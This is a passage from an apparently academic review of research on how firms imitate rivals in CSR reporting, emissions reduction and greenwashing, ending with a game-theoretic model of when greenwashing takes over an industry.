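Reports also tend to be more alike among companies that follow global standards. In *Harmonization in CSR Reporting*, Fortanier, Kolk and Pinkse (2011) scored the 2004 reports of the world's 250 largest companies on 25 items. Companies that followed GRI or other global standards, such as the United Nations Global Compact, differed less by country and reported more. Stricter enforcement of a standard did not make reports more alike. In *Harmonization and differences in CSR reporting of US and German companies*, Einwiller, Ruppel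 and Schnauber (2016) compared the text of reports using software and also found more similarity among companies that followed global standards, especially GRI, but German companies still wrote more about the environment and American ones more about the community. In *Towards Mandatory International Corporate Social Responsibility Standards*, Nomura (2024) found in 2,085 yearly observations from 17 EU countries that reports became more uniform as companies used more sets of guidelines.

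Companies choose whether to follow these standards, and the ones that do may already have resembled each other. Nomura tried to correct for this, and the result held. Three studies with different samples and methods found that companies using shared guidelines produce more similar reports, and the mechanism is easy to understand.

Templates can also make reports look copied when researchers have not shown any copying. In *Environmental reporting in the Spanish wind energy sector*, Moseñe, Burritt and colleagues followed Spain's seven main wind power producers from 2005 to 2009. The differences between the companies' reports narrowed, and the researchers concluded that imitation had replaced the institutional pressure that first led the companies to report. But they measured the reports against GRI's own indicators, so the companies would have converged on that measure without any imitation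 if each was getting better at following GRI. GRI also introduced a supplement for electric utilities in 2008. A template for one industry makes reports more alike within that industry, which is where researchers look for copying.

Cannizzaro and colleagues avoided the template by studying letters to shareholders, which do not have one. They took 156 letters from large European companies for the 2022 financial year, recorded which of 18 topics each letter discussed, and scored every pair of companies on how much their topics overlapped. Since each company appears in many pairs, the pairs are not independent, so the researchers repeatedly shuffled the companies' characteristics to see what results chance would produce.

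Cannizzaro and colleagues compared executives' letters from a single year and found that those from companies in the same sector were not significantly more alike than other pairs (p = 0.34). Nor were letters from companies that were both inside or both outside the EU (p = 0.28). Letters from the same cultural region, such as Nordic or Latin Europe, were slightly more alike (p = 0.0045). Comparing companies by sector is a crude test of imitation, because a sector as broad as "industrials" contains many firms that have no reason to watch each other. With only one year of letters, the study also could not show whether one company followed another. Still, if companies routinely copied their industry's environmental messages, some resemblance should have appeared in letters that executives were free to write as they liked.

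The six years that Aerts and colleagues first studied had ended by 2003, when GRI was only a few years old, so most of the convergence they found must have had other causes, such as copying or national rules. In more recent reports, templates probably account for a large part of the similarity in which topics companies cover, though these studies do not show what percentage.

A shared template does not rule out a peer effect, because companies may copy the decision to use one. If a company called Alder adopts the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) guidelines because its rival Birch has, Birch has changed Alder's behaviour, even though the contents of Alder's report come from GRI. Researchers cannot detect this by comparing companies that use the guidelines with companies that don't. They would have to record when each company adopted the guidelines and find something that led one company to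 adopt them without directly affecting its rivals. To detect copying of the contents as well, they could check whether details the guidelines leave open, such as the wording of a passage or the choice of an example, had appeared in a particular rival's report the year before.

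## When a rival commits to environmental action, do firms match it in deeds or only in words?

Companies with similar reports may still pollute very differently. Cao and colleagues' study of close shareholder votes provides the best evidence on whether firms also follow their rivals' commitments. The final paper appeared in *Management Science* in December 2019. The detailed numbers come from drafts from 2016 and 2017, and the published figures may differ.

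### After a close vote

Cao and colleagues collected 1,407 votes on CSR proposals at American companies between 1997 and 2011. Of these, 431 concerned the environment, and the rest covered matters such as workforce diversity and human rights. The researchers then looked at 3,452 listed companies that had not held the vote but sold products similar to those of a company that had.

Cao and colleagues measured what these peers did using ratings from KLD, an American research firm. KLD gives a company one point for each "strength", such as a recycling programme, and one for each "concern", such as heavy emissions. They divided each count by the highest possible count for that year, then subtracted concerns from strengths. If KLD lists five environmental strengths and five concerns, a firm with two strengths and three concerns scores 2/5 − 3/5 = −0.2. They added the scores for environment, community,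 diversity and employee relations to get a total that can run from −4 to +4, but the average was −0.13 and the standard deviation 0.42.

One example of the comparison is between the peers of Massey Energy, where a shareholder proposal narrowly failed, and those of IDACORP, where one narrowly passed. Massey's shareholders voted on whether to ask for a report on how the company was responding to pressure over carbon dioxide, and IDACORP's voted on whether to ask for numerical targets for cutting greenhouse gases. The 2017 draft dates the votes to both 2009 and 2010, but they probably took place in May 2009, because the proposals set deadlines in the autumn of that year. In the year after the votes, Massey's 49 peers had an average score of −0.62, and IDACORP's 55 peers averaged −0.20.

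Those two numbers alone are weak evidence of a vote's effect. Massey's peers included Marathon Oil, and IDACORP's included a gas supplier, Northwest Natural Gas, so the two groups may have differed just as much the year before. Such differences should average out only over many votes.

Across all votes in the main range, peers scored 0.16 points higher in the following year if the rival's proposal had narrowly passed than if it had narrowly failed. Cao and colleagues describe this as about 30% of a standard deviation, although with a standard deviation of 0.42 it is closer to 38%. When they halved the range of votes, the estimate fell to 0.10, or 24% of a standard deviation. The effect disappeared when they replaced each peer with a company of similar size and finances that did not compete with the voting firm.

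Winning proposals were rare, however. Only 945 of the 38,630 peer observations belong to firms whose rival had passed one. A voting company had about 27 peers on average, so these observations probably come from only about 35 votes.

Bach and Metzger (2019), in *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?*, give another reason for caution. Using shareholder proposals from 2003 to 2016, they found that management won close votes disproportionately often and warned researchers against routinely treating such votes as random. Cao and colleagues found no significant sign of this in their sample, but with so few winning proposals their test could easily have missed it. The problem is probably less serious for a study of rivals than for a study of the voting companies. A board that fails to defeat a proposal may be unusually weak or willing to accept it, but there is no obvious reason its competitors'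 boards would be too.

### New initiatives and old harms

A higher score could mean that peers did more good, did less harm or both. In the 2017 draft, a narrow win at a rival raised peers' strengths by 0.07 points, a statistically significant amount. It lowered their concerns by only 0.02, which could easily be chance. Peers seem to have added positive initiatives without clearly reducing the harms on their record.

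Some of those initiatives may have been only words. KLD's environmental strengths include pollution prevention, recycling and clean energy, but also publishing a substantial environmental report and signing the CERES Principles, a code of environmental conduct. KLD's environmental concerns, which include hazardous waste, regulatory problems and substantial emissions, are harder to reduce with words alone.

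Concerns are also a crude measure. A refinery that cut its emissions by a tenth would probably still be a substantial emitter and keep its point for that concern, and a year is a short time to rebuild a plant. The estimate's margin of error includes a fall in concerns of about 0.07, as large as the estimated rise in strengths. The lack of a measured fall in concerns therefore suggests, but does not prove, that peers kept polluting as before.

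Cao and colleagues also found that peers tended to respond in the area the proposal addressed. After an environmental proposal narrowly passed, peers' environmental scores were 0.20 points higher. That is surprisingly large, since the standard deviation of those scores was only 0.12. The results for proposals on employee relations are just as extreme and come from only 128 peer observations, so the direction of both results is easier to believe than their size.

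Peers' responses also seemed to depend on whether the rival kept its commitment. Their scores rose by 0.27 when there was evidence that the voting company had carried out a winning proposal, and fell by 0.05 when there was none. But companies choose whether to carry out a non-binding proposal, so this comparison is not close to random in the way the vote was. Cao and colleagues also counted a proposal as carried out if the company published a new report in response, or if the board had recommended it before the vote, so some peers may have been responding to words rather than deeds.

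### Why rivals followed

Cao and colleagues interpreted the same response differently in each of the three versions of their work, relying on share prices each time. Over the three days around a vote, competitors' shares returned 0.58 percentage points less if the proposal narrowly passed than if it narrowly failed. Shares of companies that had a joint venture or another formal alliance with the voting firm returned 1.17 points more after a narrow win.

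In the 2016 draft, Cao and colleagues argued that CSR gives a company a competitive advantage. If Alder adopts a greener kiln, it may take customers from Birch, so Birch's shares fall and Birch then tries to catch up. They compared this with two other explanations. Birch might learn from Alder that CSR is profitable, or it might follow the herd at its shareholders' expense. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of share prices after a narrow win:

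| Explanation | Competitors' shares | Partners' shares |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive advantage | Fall | Rise |
| Learning that CSR pays | Rise | Rise |
| Costly herding | Fall | Fall |

The results matched the first row, and the 2016 draft rejected the other two explanations.

In the 2017 draft, Cao and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion about competitors from the same returns. They now argued that alliance partners share information and can therefore follow each other sensibly, whereas competitors know less and copy to "keep up with the Joneses", which they called "uninformed herding". This version of the herding explanation allows partners' shares to rise, so the table no longer distinguishes herding from competitive advantage.

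In the published paper's abstract, Cao and colleagues return to competition, describing the response as strategic and stressing that share prices fell for the peers that would find it hardest to catch up. Liang took the same view in a university news article by Sim (2018), calling a successful proposal "bad news for rival firms". He also described a "multiplier" effect, in which more CSR at one company leads its rivals to do more.

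Share prices alone cannot settle the matter, because investors traded before the peers had changed anything. They may have expected Birch to lose customers, to waste money on copying, or to spend money sensibly just to keep its place. The fall in share prices is evidence against the simplest learning account, in which a rival's vote is good news for everyone. The 2016 draft's case against herding is weaker, because it depends on a rise in partners' shares that was estimated from 242 observations and was significant only at the 10% level.

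Comparing richer and poorer competitors is more informative. In the 2017 draft, share prices fell clearly only among firms that had trouble raising money. Both drafts' explanations fit this result, since such firms may struggle to catch up or may be least able to afford waste. But the 2016 draft also reports that these firms raised their CSR scores less than better-funded ones did. If investors were punishing wasteful copying, shares should have fallen most at the firms that went on to copy most. This favours the competitive explanation, although even a small programme could strain a poor company.

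The effect was also concentrated among peers of companies facing strong competition from similar products, at 0.17 points compared with a statistically insignificant 0.05 elsewhere. Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, though, because alliance partners raised their scores by 0.48 points, more than competitors did, although that estimate comes from only 217 observations. Partners may have other reasons to follow, such as learning directly from each other or needing to work together on the same initiative.

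Whether following paid off is also unclear. Peers had higher profitability and sales growth two years after a rival's narrow win, according to the 2016 draft, but they lost market share between the first and second years, according to the 2017 draft. Both can be true if other companies grew even faster, but they give different impressions of what the peers gained.

In *Institutional Investor Horizon and CSR Peer Imitation*, a 2026 study of close votes, Bhattacharya, Li and colleagues looked at who owned the peer firms. Those with many long-term investors improved their CSR performance in the following year, despite the initial fall in share prices. This imitation raised their value by making their cash flows less risky. Smaller, younger and financially weaker firms benefited more, as did firms in more competitive industries, which Bhattacharya and colleagues explain by rivalry-based imitation.

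This finding makes the stock market's first reaction a poor guide to whether copying is wasteful. Long-term owners may let managers make investments that pay off only after several years. But they also choose which companies to buy and may prefer firms that were already planning to improve. The study therefore gives better evidence that firms with long-term owners follow their rivals than that the owners cause them to.

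Some support comes from outside the United States. In *The peer effects of corporate social responsibility in China*, Ding, Huang and Ding found that peers played a significant role in companies' CSR strategies. They had published their research design in advance, which made it harder to choose a method that gave the desired result.

### Peers and measured pollution

CSR ratings reflect both what firms say and what they do, so researchers interested in deeds have turned to emissions data. In *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, Sharkey and Bromley (2015) asked whether a firm polluted less when KLD rated more of its peers on environmental performance. They measured pollution using the toxic emissions that American firms report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

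They expected rated peers to influence a firm in several ways. Ratings let customers and investors compare firms, and they help poor performers identify firms to learn from. Even an unrated firm might clean up if it expected KLD to rate it next. Firms can also cut some emissions quickly and cheaply. One electronics company reduced its lead emissions by replacing a solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18. An electrical equipment firm reduced its copper emissions by cutting copper wire more precisely. A chemicals company sent supervisors to look for leaks every four hours.

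Sharkey and Bromley found that having more rated peers was often associated with lower emissions. The relationship varied with whether the firm itself had a good rating, a bad rating or none, and often with local competition and regulation. This suggests that peers can affect how much a firm pollutes, but it does not show firms matching a rival's commitment, because KLD had started rating the peers without their having promised anything. The whole industry may also have been attracting more attention at the time, which could help explain the lower emissions.

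In *Green links*, Asgharian, Dzieliński and colleagues come closer to testing whether firms match each other. They linked companies around the world that named each other as competitors, customers or suppliers between 2004 and 2019, and asked whether a firm's carbon intensity (carbon dioxide emissions divided by revenue) followed that of the companies it was linked to. They preferred this measure to environmental scores, which include policies and targets that firms can announce without cutting emissions.

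Carbon intensity spread from firms to their competitors. An apparent effect between customers and suppliers did not hold up and seemed to reflect industry trends. The competitor effect survived two further tests, one using changes in countries' environmental regulation and the other checking whether the link was absent in years when the two firms were not listed as competitors. The effect was strongest in concentrated industries and weaker for firms with large market shares, which is consistent with firms watching their rivals closely when they have few, and with weaker firms following stronger ones.

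However, carbon intensity can fall without any change in emissions. Suppose Alder emits 800,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and earns $100 million, for an intensity of 8,000 tonnes per million dollars. If the price of cement rises by a quarter, Alder earns $125 million and its intensity drops to 6,400, though its kilns burn as much fuel as before. Birch also sells cement, so its intensity falls too. Adjusting for industry trends partly solves this problem, but prices may be more similar among close competitors than across their industry as a whole.

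Asgharian and colleagues also found a stronger effect when the competitor had reduced its intensity and when the firm's own intensity started high. They see this as a sign that peer pressure mostly improves performance. They may be right, but a firm with unusually high intensity in one year is likely to have lower intensity later even without peer pressure.

Statements by one firm can also change the behaviour of firms that are not its competitors. Cho, Kim and Yang (2021), in the working paper *Governance Externalities of Climate-Related Disclosures*, asked whether a plant cut its greenhouse gas emissions, compared with plants elsewhere, after another firm with a plant in the same American county started to publish information about its climate risks.

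The study used 6,304 yearly observations of plants from 2010 to 2019 and excluded firms that had started to publish climate information themselves. Emissions fell at plants near the disclosing company but not at the same firms' plants in other counties. A company-wide climate policy would have affected both groups of plants. If the firms had moved production to other counties, emissions there should have risen.

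Cho and colleagues think the disclosure draws the attention of local residents and activists, who then pressure other plants. In support of this, emissions fell more in counties with higher incomes and more education, and they also fell among private firms, which have no stock-market investors to please. Emissions had not already been falling before the disclosure, which is some evidence against a common cause such as a newly elected green politician. It is still a little hard to believe that many residents read a food company's climate report, but the local results fit public pressure better than imitation.

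*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) gives the clearest account of firms using each other's figures. The EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires thousands of industrial facilities to measure and report their emissions. Tomar found that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after the data became public. Measuring emissions without publishing the data did not seem to reduce them.

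Tomar attributes the cuts to benchmarking. If Birch learns that its kilns emit more per tonne of cement than Alder's, it has a realistic target and a reason to look for waste. SMU Cox, the business school where Tomar worked, reported that he had expected pressure from investors, regulators and environmental groups to drive the cuts, but found that facilities were more concerned with their peers' disclosures.

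According to Tomar, firms were worried about future legislation, under which a plant that emitted much more than its peers might have had the most to lose. Competition for customers does not seem to have been the motive. The process is therefore a mixture of copying and coercion, since Birch learns from Alder's figures but might not act on them without the threat of a law. Tomar noted in a later article that other research points to investor scrutiny, so disclosure could also reduce emissions in other ways.

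Many American power companies were replacing coal with cheaper gas during these years, and any estimate of this kind has to account for that. But Cho and colleagues cite a similar result from Britain, where firms that had to disclose their emissions cut them by about 8% relative to other European firms. Because the two countries have different energy markets, the similar results are less likely to be a coincidence.

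### Early and late joiners

Climate Challenge, an American programme, had less encouraging results. The US Department of Energy and the electricity industry set it up in the 1990s, and utilities that joined made voluntary pledges to limit their greenhouse gases. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) examined the years 1995 to 2000 and found no significant difference overall in emissions reductions between utilities that joined and those that did not.

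Early joiners, however, cut their emissions more than late joiners, whose participation Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe as more symbolic. The early joiners had faced more political pressure in their states and had closer ties to the industry's trade association.

Mimetic isomorphism would predict this. When a programme is new, a utility has little to gain from membership alone. Once many respected utilities belong, membership becomes a sign of respectability, and a company that stays out may have to explain why. A late joiner can look respectable by signing up, since outsiders can see who has joined more easily than who has kept a pledge.

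Less cynical explanations could account for part of the difference. A utility that joined late had less time to change its power plants before the study ended. Some early joiners may also have already planned their cuts and joined because the pledge would cost them little. In that case, the programme attracted cleaner companies first but did not cause their cuts.

Cao and colleagues measured what peers did one year after a close vote, so they mainly observed prompt followers. If CSR initiatives spread as Climate Challenge membership did, later followers would be more likely to match their rivals only in words.

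### When deeds follow

Publishing comparable figures seems to help. Climate Challenge let utilities display a commitment, whereas the EPA's reporting programme let each facility see how its emissions compared with others'. Tomar found that measurement alone had little effect, which suggests that facilities acted once they or others could compare results, not simply because measuring their emissions for the first time revealed waste.

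Whether a firm follows a rival also depends on money, at least for costly changes. In the 2016 draft of Cao and colleagues' paper, poorer competitors followed less, even though their share prices suffered more. *Social Networks and Corporate Environmental Policy* (2024), a working paper on American firms whose directors know each other, also found that firms with enough financial resources were more likely to learn from their contacts. Cheap improvements, such as checking for leaks, should therefore spread more easily than expensive ones, such as a new kiln.

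The same paper shows that bad environmental conduct can also spread between firms. It covers 2009 to 2019 and uses news reports of environmental misconduct. A company's own environmental policy tended to deteriorate after minor bad news about a connected firm, but tended to improve when the news was severe. Environmental penalties produced a similar pattern, with firms correcting their own conduct after a connected firm received a significant punishment.

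A company that sees a contact get away with poor conduct may conclude that nobody minds or that the risk is low. The study cannot easily separate these explanations, and severe misconduct may also prompt regulators to inspect other firms directly. Its main results use KLD ratings, but firms with connected directors also had similar carbon emissions, so the resemblance went beyond what they said. When a director who connected two firms died, the firms' environmental policies became less similar, which makes it more likely that the connection itself had an effect.

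## Does exaggeration itself spread from firm to firm?

Companies tend to exaggerate their environmental record more when their directors also sit on the boards of firms that exaggerate theirs. Researchers have found a similar pattern among firms in the same industry and, more weakly, in the same region. Nearly all of this evidence comes from China. Most of it also relies on the disclosure–performance gap, which can widen across a group of firms even if none of them is copying another.

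### Shared directors

An Alder director who also sits on a bank's board sees how the bank prepares its environmental report, what it leaves out and whether anybody objects, and can bring this knowledge to Alder. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Peer effects of ESG greenwashing within board networks*, found that greenwashing spread between companies that shared directors. The finding held when they used methods meant to separate influence from shared causes, and when they tested other explanations.

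Chen and colleagues attribute the spread to information passed on by shared directors, to social pressure, and to competition within industries. Only the first requires two boards to share a director. A board can feel pressure to match respectable companies just by knowing what they publish, and rivals can read each other's reports.

Chen and colleagues argue that, because exaggeration brings real benefits, firms adopt more sophisticated strategies than merely copying the text of each other's ESG reports. For example, the bank might report the small emissions from its offices and leave out those of the companies it lends to. Alder could do much the same by reporting on its headquarters and saying little about its kilns. The two reports might not share a single sentence, so software that looks for copied wording would miss the connection.

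But two firms that had never influenced each other would also use different wording, so the absence of copied text can't show that a strategy spread. The argument depends on how well the other tests ruled out shared causes.

Companies that greenwashed initially gained unusually high share returns and cheaper debt, but investors later turned against them. This delay may help explain why firms copy a practice that eventually harms them. Haunschild suggested that organisations copy what seems to have worked for others. A director who sees one company's share price rise after greenwashing may recommend the same approach to a second board before investors turn against the first company.

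Directors may do well even if their companies eventually don't. Those involved in spreading greenwashing had higher pay and longer tenure, and their companies received more environmental subsidies. These could be rewards for exaggeration, but they may partly reflect influence the directors already had, since well-connected directors probably earn more, stay longer and have better access to officials anyway.

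The peer effect was stronger in companies with weak governance or overconfident chief executives, and in places with lax law enforcement. That is what one would expect if firms copy exaggeration when they think they will go unpunished. It was also stronger among larger firms with a higher market position, which is harder to explain. According to Asaba and Lieberman's information argument, small firms should copy large ones. But large companies may share directors with more firms, and a leader in cement has no special knowledge of how banks or retailers present themselves, so it may have reason to copy them.

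### Industries and regions

Chinese researchers were studying this clustering before the board-network paper. Huang Rongbing, Xie Xiaojun and Zhou Huifen wrote about "isomorphic" greenwashing in 2020, and Chen Lingfang wrote about regional peer effects among listed industrial companies in 2023. A 2024 review by Fu, Cao and colleagues, *The research progress, literature review and prospects on enterprises greenwashing*, describes a bandwagon effect that makes the problem escalate. Once firms in an industry behave alike and outsiders struggle to detect the exaggeration, firms can gain far more from it than they lose.

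Zhang, Li and Jia (2026), in *On the Peer Effects of Corporate Carbon Disclosure Whitewashing*, give detailed estimates for carbon claims, from 14,343 yearly observations of companies. Their version of the gap subtracts a standardised score for cutting carbon from a standardised score for the amount of carbon-related text a company publishes. They asked whether a firm's gap followed its peers' average gap from the year before, and separately whether it followed the largest gap among those peers. These are the coefficients after adjusting for company characteristics, the year, and industry or region:

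| Peer group | Peers' average gap | Largest gap among peers |
|---|---|---|
| Same industry | 0.685 | 0.066 |
| Same region | 0.148 | 0.049 |

The estimate for the average peer gap (0.685) is about ten times the estimate for the largest gap in the industry (0.066), but the two aren't directly comparable because one firm can raise the largest gap by a point, while raising the average by a point takes larger changes across the industry. In an industry of 21 firms, each firm has 20 peers, so a one-point rise at a single rival raises the peer average by 0.05 points, which predicts a rise of about 0.034 points in the firm's own gap. If that rival already had the largest gap, the other estimate predicts a rise of 0.066 points. One extreme exaggerator may therefore have more influence than an ordinary rival.

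The industry estimate of 0.685 seems too large to reflect copying alone. If it did, by Manski's formula, an outside push that initially raised every firm's gap by one point would eventually raise it by about 3.2 points (1 ÷ (1 − 0.685)). Some of the estimate more plausibly comes from trends that affect a whole industry over several years.

Firms that received more attention from the media and financial analysts followed their industry's average more closely, although press coverage might be expected to discourage exaggeration. This contrasts with Aerts and colleagues' finding that environmental reports converged less among companies with more media exposure. Companies may learn about their rivals' claims from coverage that hasn't verified them. Zhang, Li and Jia also looked at how often people searched online for "environmental pollution". Copying was slightly weaker when searches were more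 frequent, but most of these estimates were too imprecise to rely on.

In the May 2026 preprint *A Study on the Industry Peer Effect of Corporate ESG Greenwashing Behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and Yang studied industrial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2012 to 2022 and again found a peer effect. They concluded that it arose because firms outside the leading group learned from their industry's benchmark companies, and because firms in highly competitive industries exaggerated to protect their market position.

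In their account, following a leader reduces the risk of a bad decision and also eases the moral pressure of doing something wrong. A manager who knows that a claim is false learns nothing about its truth from seeing the leader make it, but does learn that a respected company makes such claims and seems to get away with it. Imitation of this kind is closer to copying to avoid blame than to an information cascade.

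Splitting firms into leaders and followers, or industries into more and less competitive ones, can't fully separate learning from rivalry, because a small cement maker in a crowded market may copy the leader for both reasons. A better test would be whether followers drop a claim after a regulator rules against the leader's version. More copying in competitive industries does not show that those industries greenwash more overall, since firms can also copy restraint.

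### Pressure that looks like copying

Exaggeration can also pass between firms through commercial pressure. Wang, Zhou and He (2026), in *The supply-chain spillover effect of green finance policy on corporate greenwashing*, studied listed Chinese companies from 2012 to 2022, a period when China created pilot zones for green finance. Customers inside the zones caused suppliers outside them to greenwash more. According to Wang, Zhou and He, these customers expected their suppliers to meet green standards, which raised the suppliers' costs and strained their businesses. Exaggerating was cheaper for the suppliers than changing how they made things.

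A supplier in this position need not know what its customer's environmental report says, but a researcher who saw both companies' gaps rise might well conclude that the supplier had copied the customer. The same problem may affect research on board networks, because companies that share directors may also trade with each other. Zhang, Li and Jia looked at supply chains and found only a weak link between the firms' gaps, with coefficients of 0.05 or less, but they had just 471 observations.

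### When the measure moves a whole industry

Suppose a new rule requires every steelmaker to report on carbon. The companies can publish the required text within a year, but cutting their emissions may take ten. The gap between how much they report and how well they perform therefore grows throughout the industry, even if every sentence is true. Using the peers' gap from the year before does not solve this, because some companies comply more slowly than others.

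This is a serious concern for Zhang, Li and Jia's estimates because their disclosure score measures how much companies write about carbon. In industries with strict disclosure rules, the coefficient on the largest peer gap was 0.106, compared with 0.033 in other industries. Companies under strict rules may watch the boldest exaggerator more closely, or the rules may have made all companies write more, starting with the largest.

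Rating agencies can cause a similar problem. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Peer Groups Matter*, found that four large international agencies grouped companies differently before comparing them with their peers. Refinitiv placed British American Tobacco in food and beverages, while MSCI and S&P placed it in tobacco. MSCI's tobacco group in 2014 was several times larger than S&P's, so even those two compared the company with different peers. In a simulation that kept other differences in measurement small, these choices of industry and peer group accounted for about 30% of the agencies' disagreement over whole industries.

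Researchers often calculate the gap using disclosure scores from one agency and performance scores from another. If the performance agency starts comparing cement makers with a cleaner group of companies, all the cement makers' scores could fall at once. A drop of half a standard deviation would raise every cement maker's gap by 0.5. As with the cement law, separate industry and year effects would not remove this change.

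Such changes do happen. Kim and colleagues found that after revisions in 2014, 2016 and 2018 to GICS, a widely used system for classifying industries, agencies disagreed more about the affected industries as a whole, while their disagreement over individual firms hardly changed. The effect was greater for environmental scores, which matter most for greenwashing. Kim and colleagues did not study Huazheng, the agency behind many of the Chinese performance scores, so they can't show that its scores distorted the Chinese results, but they do show that researchers should check.

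Researchers could check this by recalculating the peer effect with scores from several pairs of agencies. If firms copy each other's exaggerations, the effect should not depend much on which pair the researchers choose. They could also leave out the years in which an agency changed its industry groups.

### Evidence from other countries

Some evidence from outside China comes from investment funds. Sun, Jiang and Wang (2024), in *Contagious greenwashing investment*, studied mutual funds that present themselves as ESG investments. A fund was more likely to greenwash if other funds run by the same company did. Larger and older funds with higher management fees were more resistant, and funds managed by teams were more susceptible. Investors had trouble telling the honest funds from the others.

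These funds share an owner, and often probably a marketing department and lawyers, so one decision at head office could make them all exaggerate. To deal with this, Sun and colleagues used the variation in returns across funds as an instrument for peers' greenwashing. But that variation could also affect a fund's claims directly, since a company whose funds perform very unevenly might tell the weaker ones to attract investors with a green label. Even a convincing result for funds with one owner would be weak evidence that exaggeration spreads between competing companies.

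Other researchers have developed measures that could support a broader test. *Environmental policy and stakeholder engagement* (2024) counts a company as greenwashing if its environmental score improved while it was responsible for severe environmental damage. Of 1,218 companies in 23 developed economies, about 7% met this definition at least once between 2008 and 2020, most often in energy, utilities and materials.

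This measure depends less on how much companies write, but it misses any firm that exaggerates without causing a serious incident. It also leaves only about 85 companies (7 per cent of 1,218), spread over 13 years and many industries, so a researcher would struggle to tell whether one had influenced another.

Brendel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of NGO Activism*, collected allegations by campaign groups around the world that companies made false or misleading environmental and social claims. These are closer to greenwashing in the ordinary sense, because someone has objected to a particular claim. But the campaigns mostly targeted large, visible companies that sell to consumers or produce oil and gas. A group that has just prepared a case against one oil company may find it easy to bring a similar one against another, and accusations would then cluster even if the companies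 had never copied each other.

### A stronger test

A better study would start with a measure that can register exaggeration across a whole industry. Fu and colleagues describe one that Chinese researchers have built from 20 items a company should report on. It has two parts:

selective disclosure = 100 × (1 − items reported ÷ items that should be reported)

manipulation = 100 × (items reported only symbolically ÷ items reported)

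The final score is the geometric mean of the two, the square root of their product. If Alder reports 12 of the 20 items and six of those contain only vague promises, it scores 40 for selective disclosure and 50 for manipulation, which gives a final score of about 45. If three more of the reported items contain only vague promises the next year, its score rises to about 55. Every other cement maker's score could rise in the same way, because the formula does not compare companies with an average.

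The measure still can't detect false claims that are precise. Fu and colleagues mention an oil company on a list of greenwashers that the Chinese newspaper *Southern Weekly* began publishing in 2009. The company's actual cuts in four main pollutants differed more than tenfold from the cuts it had reported. A company that published false figures for everything would do very well on the 20-item measure, so researchers would also need to check at least some claims, chosen at random, against independent records. A sample drawn only from complaints would tend to contain the companies that campaigners or regulators already watch.

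To test whether exaggeration spreads, researchers would need something that changes one firm's claims without directly affecting its peers. *How Do Green Benchmarks Drive Broad Reductions in Corporate Greenwashing* (2026) comes closer to this than most studies of greenwashing. Using data on listed Chinese companies from 2013 to 2023, the researchers found that after a government programme certified a company's factory as green, uncertified companies in the same place and industry greenwashed less. This suggests that a good example can spread too, but local officials who encouraged one company to seek certification may also have put pressure on its neighbours.

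A design from research on corporate giving would reduce that problem. Jia, Tsang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Effects in Corporate ESG*, studied American multinationals operating in countries that introduced mandatory ESG disclosure at different times. The rules applied to local companies but not to the multinationals. If the multinationals changed their claims after the local companies did, the rules could not have required them to. The multinationals might still have acted because they expected the rules to reach them next, or because local customers had become more interested in ESG. Researchers could check for this by comparing multinationals that compete closely with the regulated companies to others that operate in the same country but sell something else.

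To test whether shared directors spread exaggeration, researchers could track one specific form of it, such as omitting subsidiaries' emissions from a company's total. They would check whether a second company began doing this after a director joined from the first, and whether companies that had nearly appointed the same person kept reporting in full.

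## Under what conditions would greenwashing take over an industry?

Exaggeration might spread to only a few firms, or it might spread until every green claim in the industry is false. Economists have built mathematical models of firms' choices to try to predict which will happen. Three recent models give different answers, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what customers believe.

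### When firms switch to whatever pays

Ille and Sanchez Carrera (2025), in *Why do firms choose to greenwash*, imagine an industry in which each firm is green, brown or greenwashing. A green firm invests in clean production. A brown firm doesn't, and makes no green claims. A greenwasher also avoids the investment but passes itself off as green. Five quantities decide which of the three pays best. The first four are shares of a brown firm's profit:

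- The premium (σ) is the extra revenue a firm earns if customers and investors think it is green.
- The green cost (c) is the cost of clean production.
- The mimicry cost (μ) is the cost of looking green. It is lower than both the premium and the green cost.
- The penalty (ρ) is the profit a greenwasher loses if the public finds it out, on top of losing the premium.
- Mimicry effectiveness (ν) measures how well a greenwasher hides, on a scale from 0 to 1.

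Suppose that the cement makers Alder and Birch would each earn 100 as brown firms, and that the premium is 0.8, the green cost 0.6, the mimicry cost 0.4 and the penalty 0.1. A green firm then earns 120 (100 + 80 − 60). A greenwasher earns 140 if it escapes detection (100 + 80 − 40) and 90 if it doesn't (100 − 10).

Detection depends on how many green claims are false:

suspicion = greenwashers ÷ (greenwashers + green firms)

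chance of detection = suspicion − mimicry effectiveness (or zero, if that is negative)

Brown firms don't affect suspicion because they claim nothing. With a mimicry effectiveness of 0.3, greenwashing pays less as it becomes more common:

| Share of green claims that are false | Chance of detection | Greenwasher's expected profit | Green firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 140 | 120 |
| 30% | 0 | 140 | 120 |
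| 50% | 20% | 130 | 120 |
| 70% | 40% | 120 | 120 |
| 90% | 60% | 110 | 120 |

Firms compare profits with one another and move towards whatever earns more. Ille and Sanchez Carrera describe this with the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing species:

growth of a strategy's share = its current share × (its profit − the average profit)

Brown firms disappear in this example because they earn 100 and green firms earn 120. The share of greenwashers rises when they earn more than 120 and falls when they earn less, so the industry settles at 70% greenwashers and 30% green firms, where both earn 120.

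The same comparison gives the condition for a complete takeover. A detected greenwasher loses the premium and pays the penalty but avoids the mimicry cost, which leaves it 50 worse off than an undetected one. A greenwasher's expected profit is 140 minus 50 times the chance of detection. This equals the green firm's 120 when the chance is 40%, so greenwashing is more profitable below that level. In symbols, the break-even chance is (c − μ) ÷ (σ − μ + ρ).

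Suspicion can't rise above 1, the level it reaches when every green claim is false. The chance of detection therefore can't rise above 1 − ν. If even that is below the break-even chance, greenwashing pays better than being green however common it becomes. This happens when

ν > (σ − c + ρ) ÷ (σ − μ + ρ)

In the example, the threshold is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. At a mimicry effectiveness of 0.7, the chance of detection never exceeds 30%, and every firm ends up greenwashing.

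An entirely green industry can't last in this model. When all claims are true, nobody is suspicious, so the first greenwasher earns 140 while everyone else earns 120. This result assumes that the public becomes suspicious only through exposure to greenwashing. If a regulator checked claims at random and caught a lone greenwasher more than 40% of the time, greenwashing would earn less than being green, and the industry could stay green.

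### What moves the threshold

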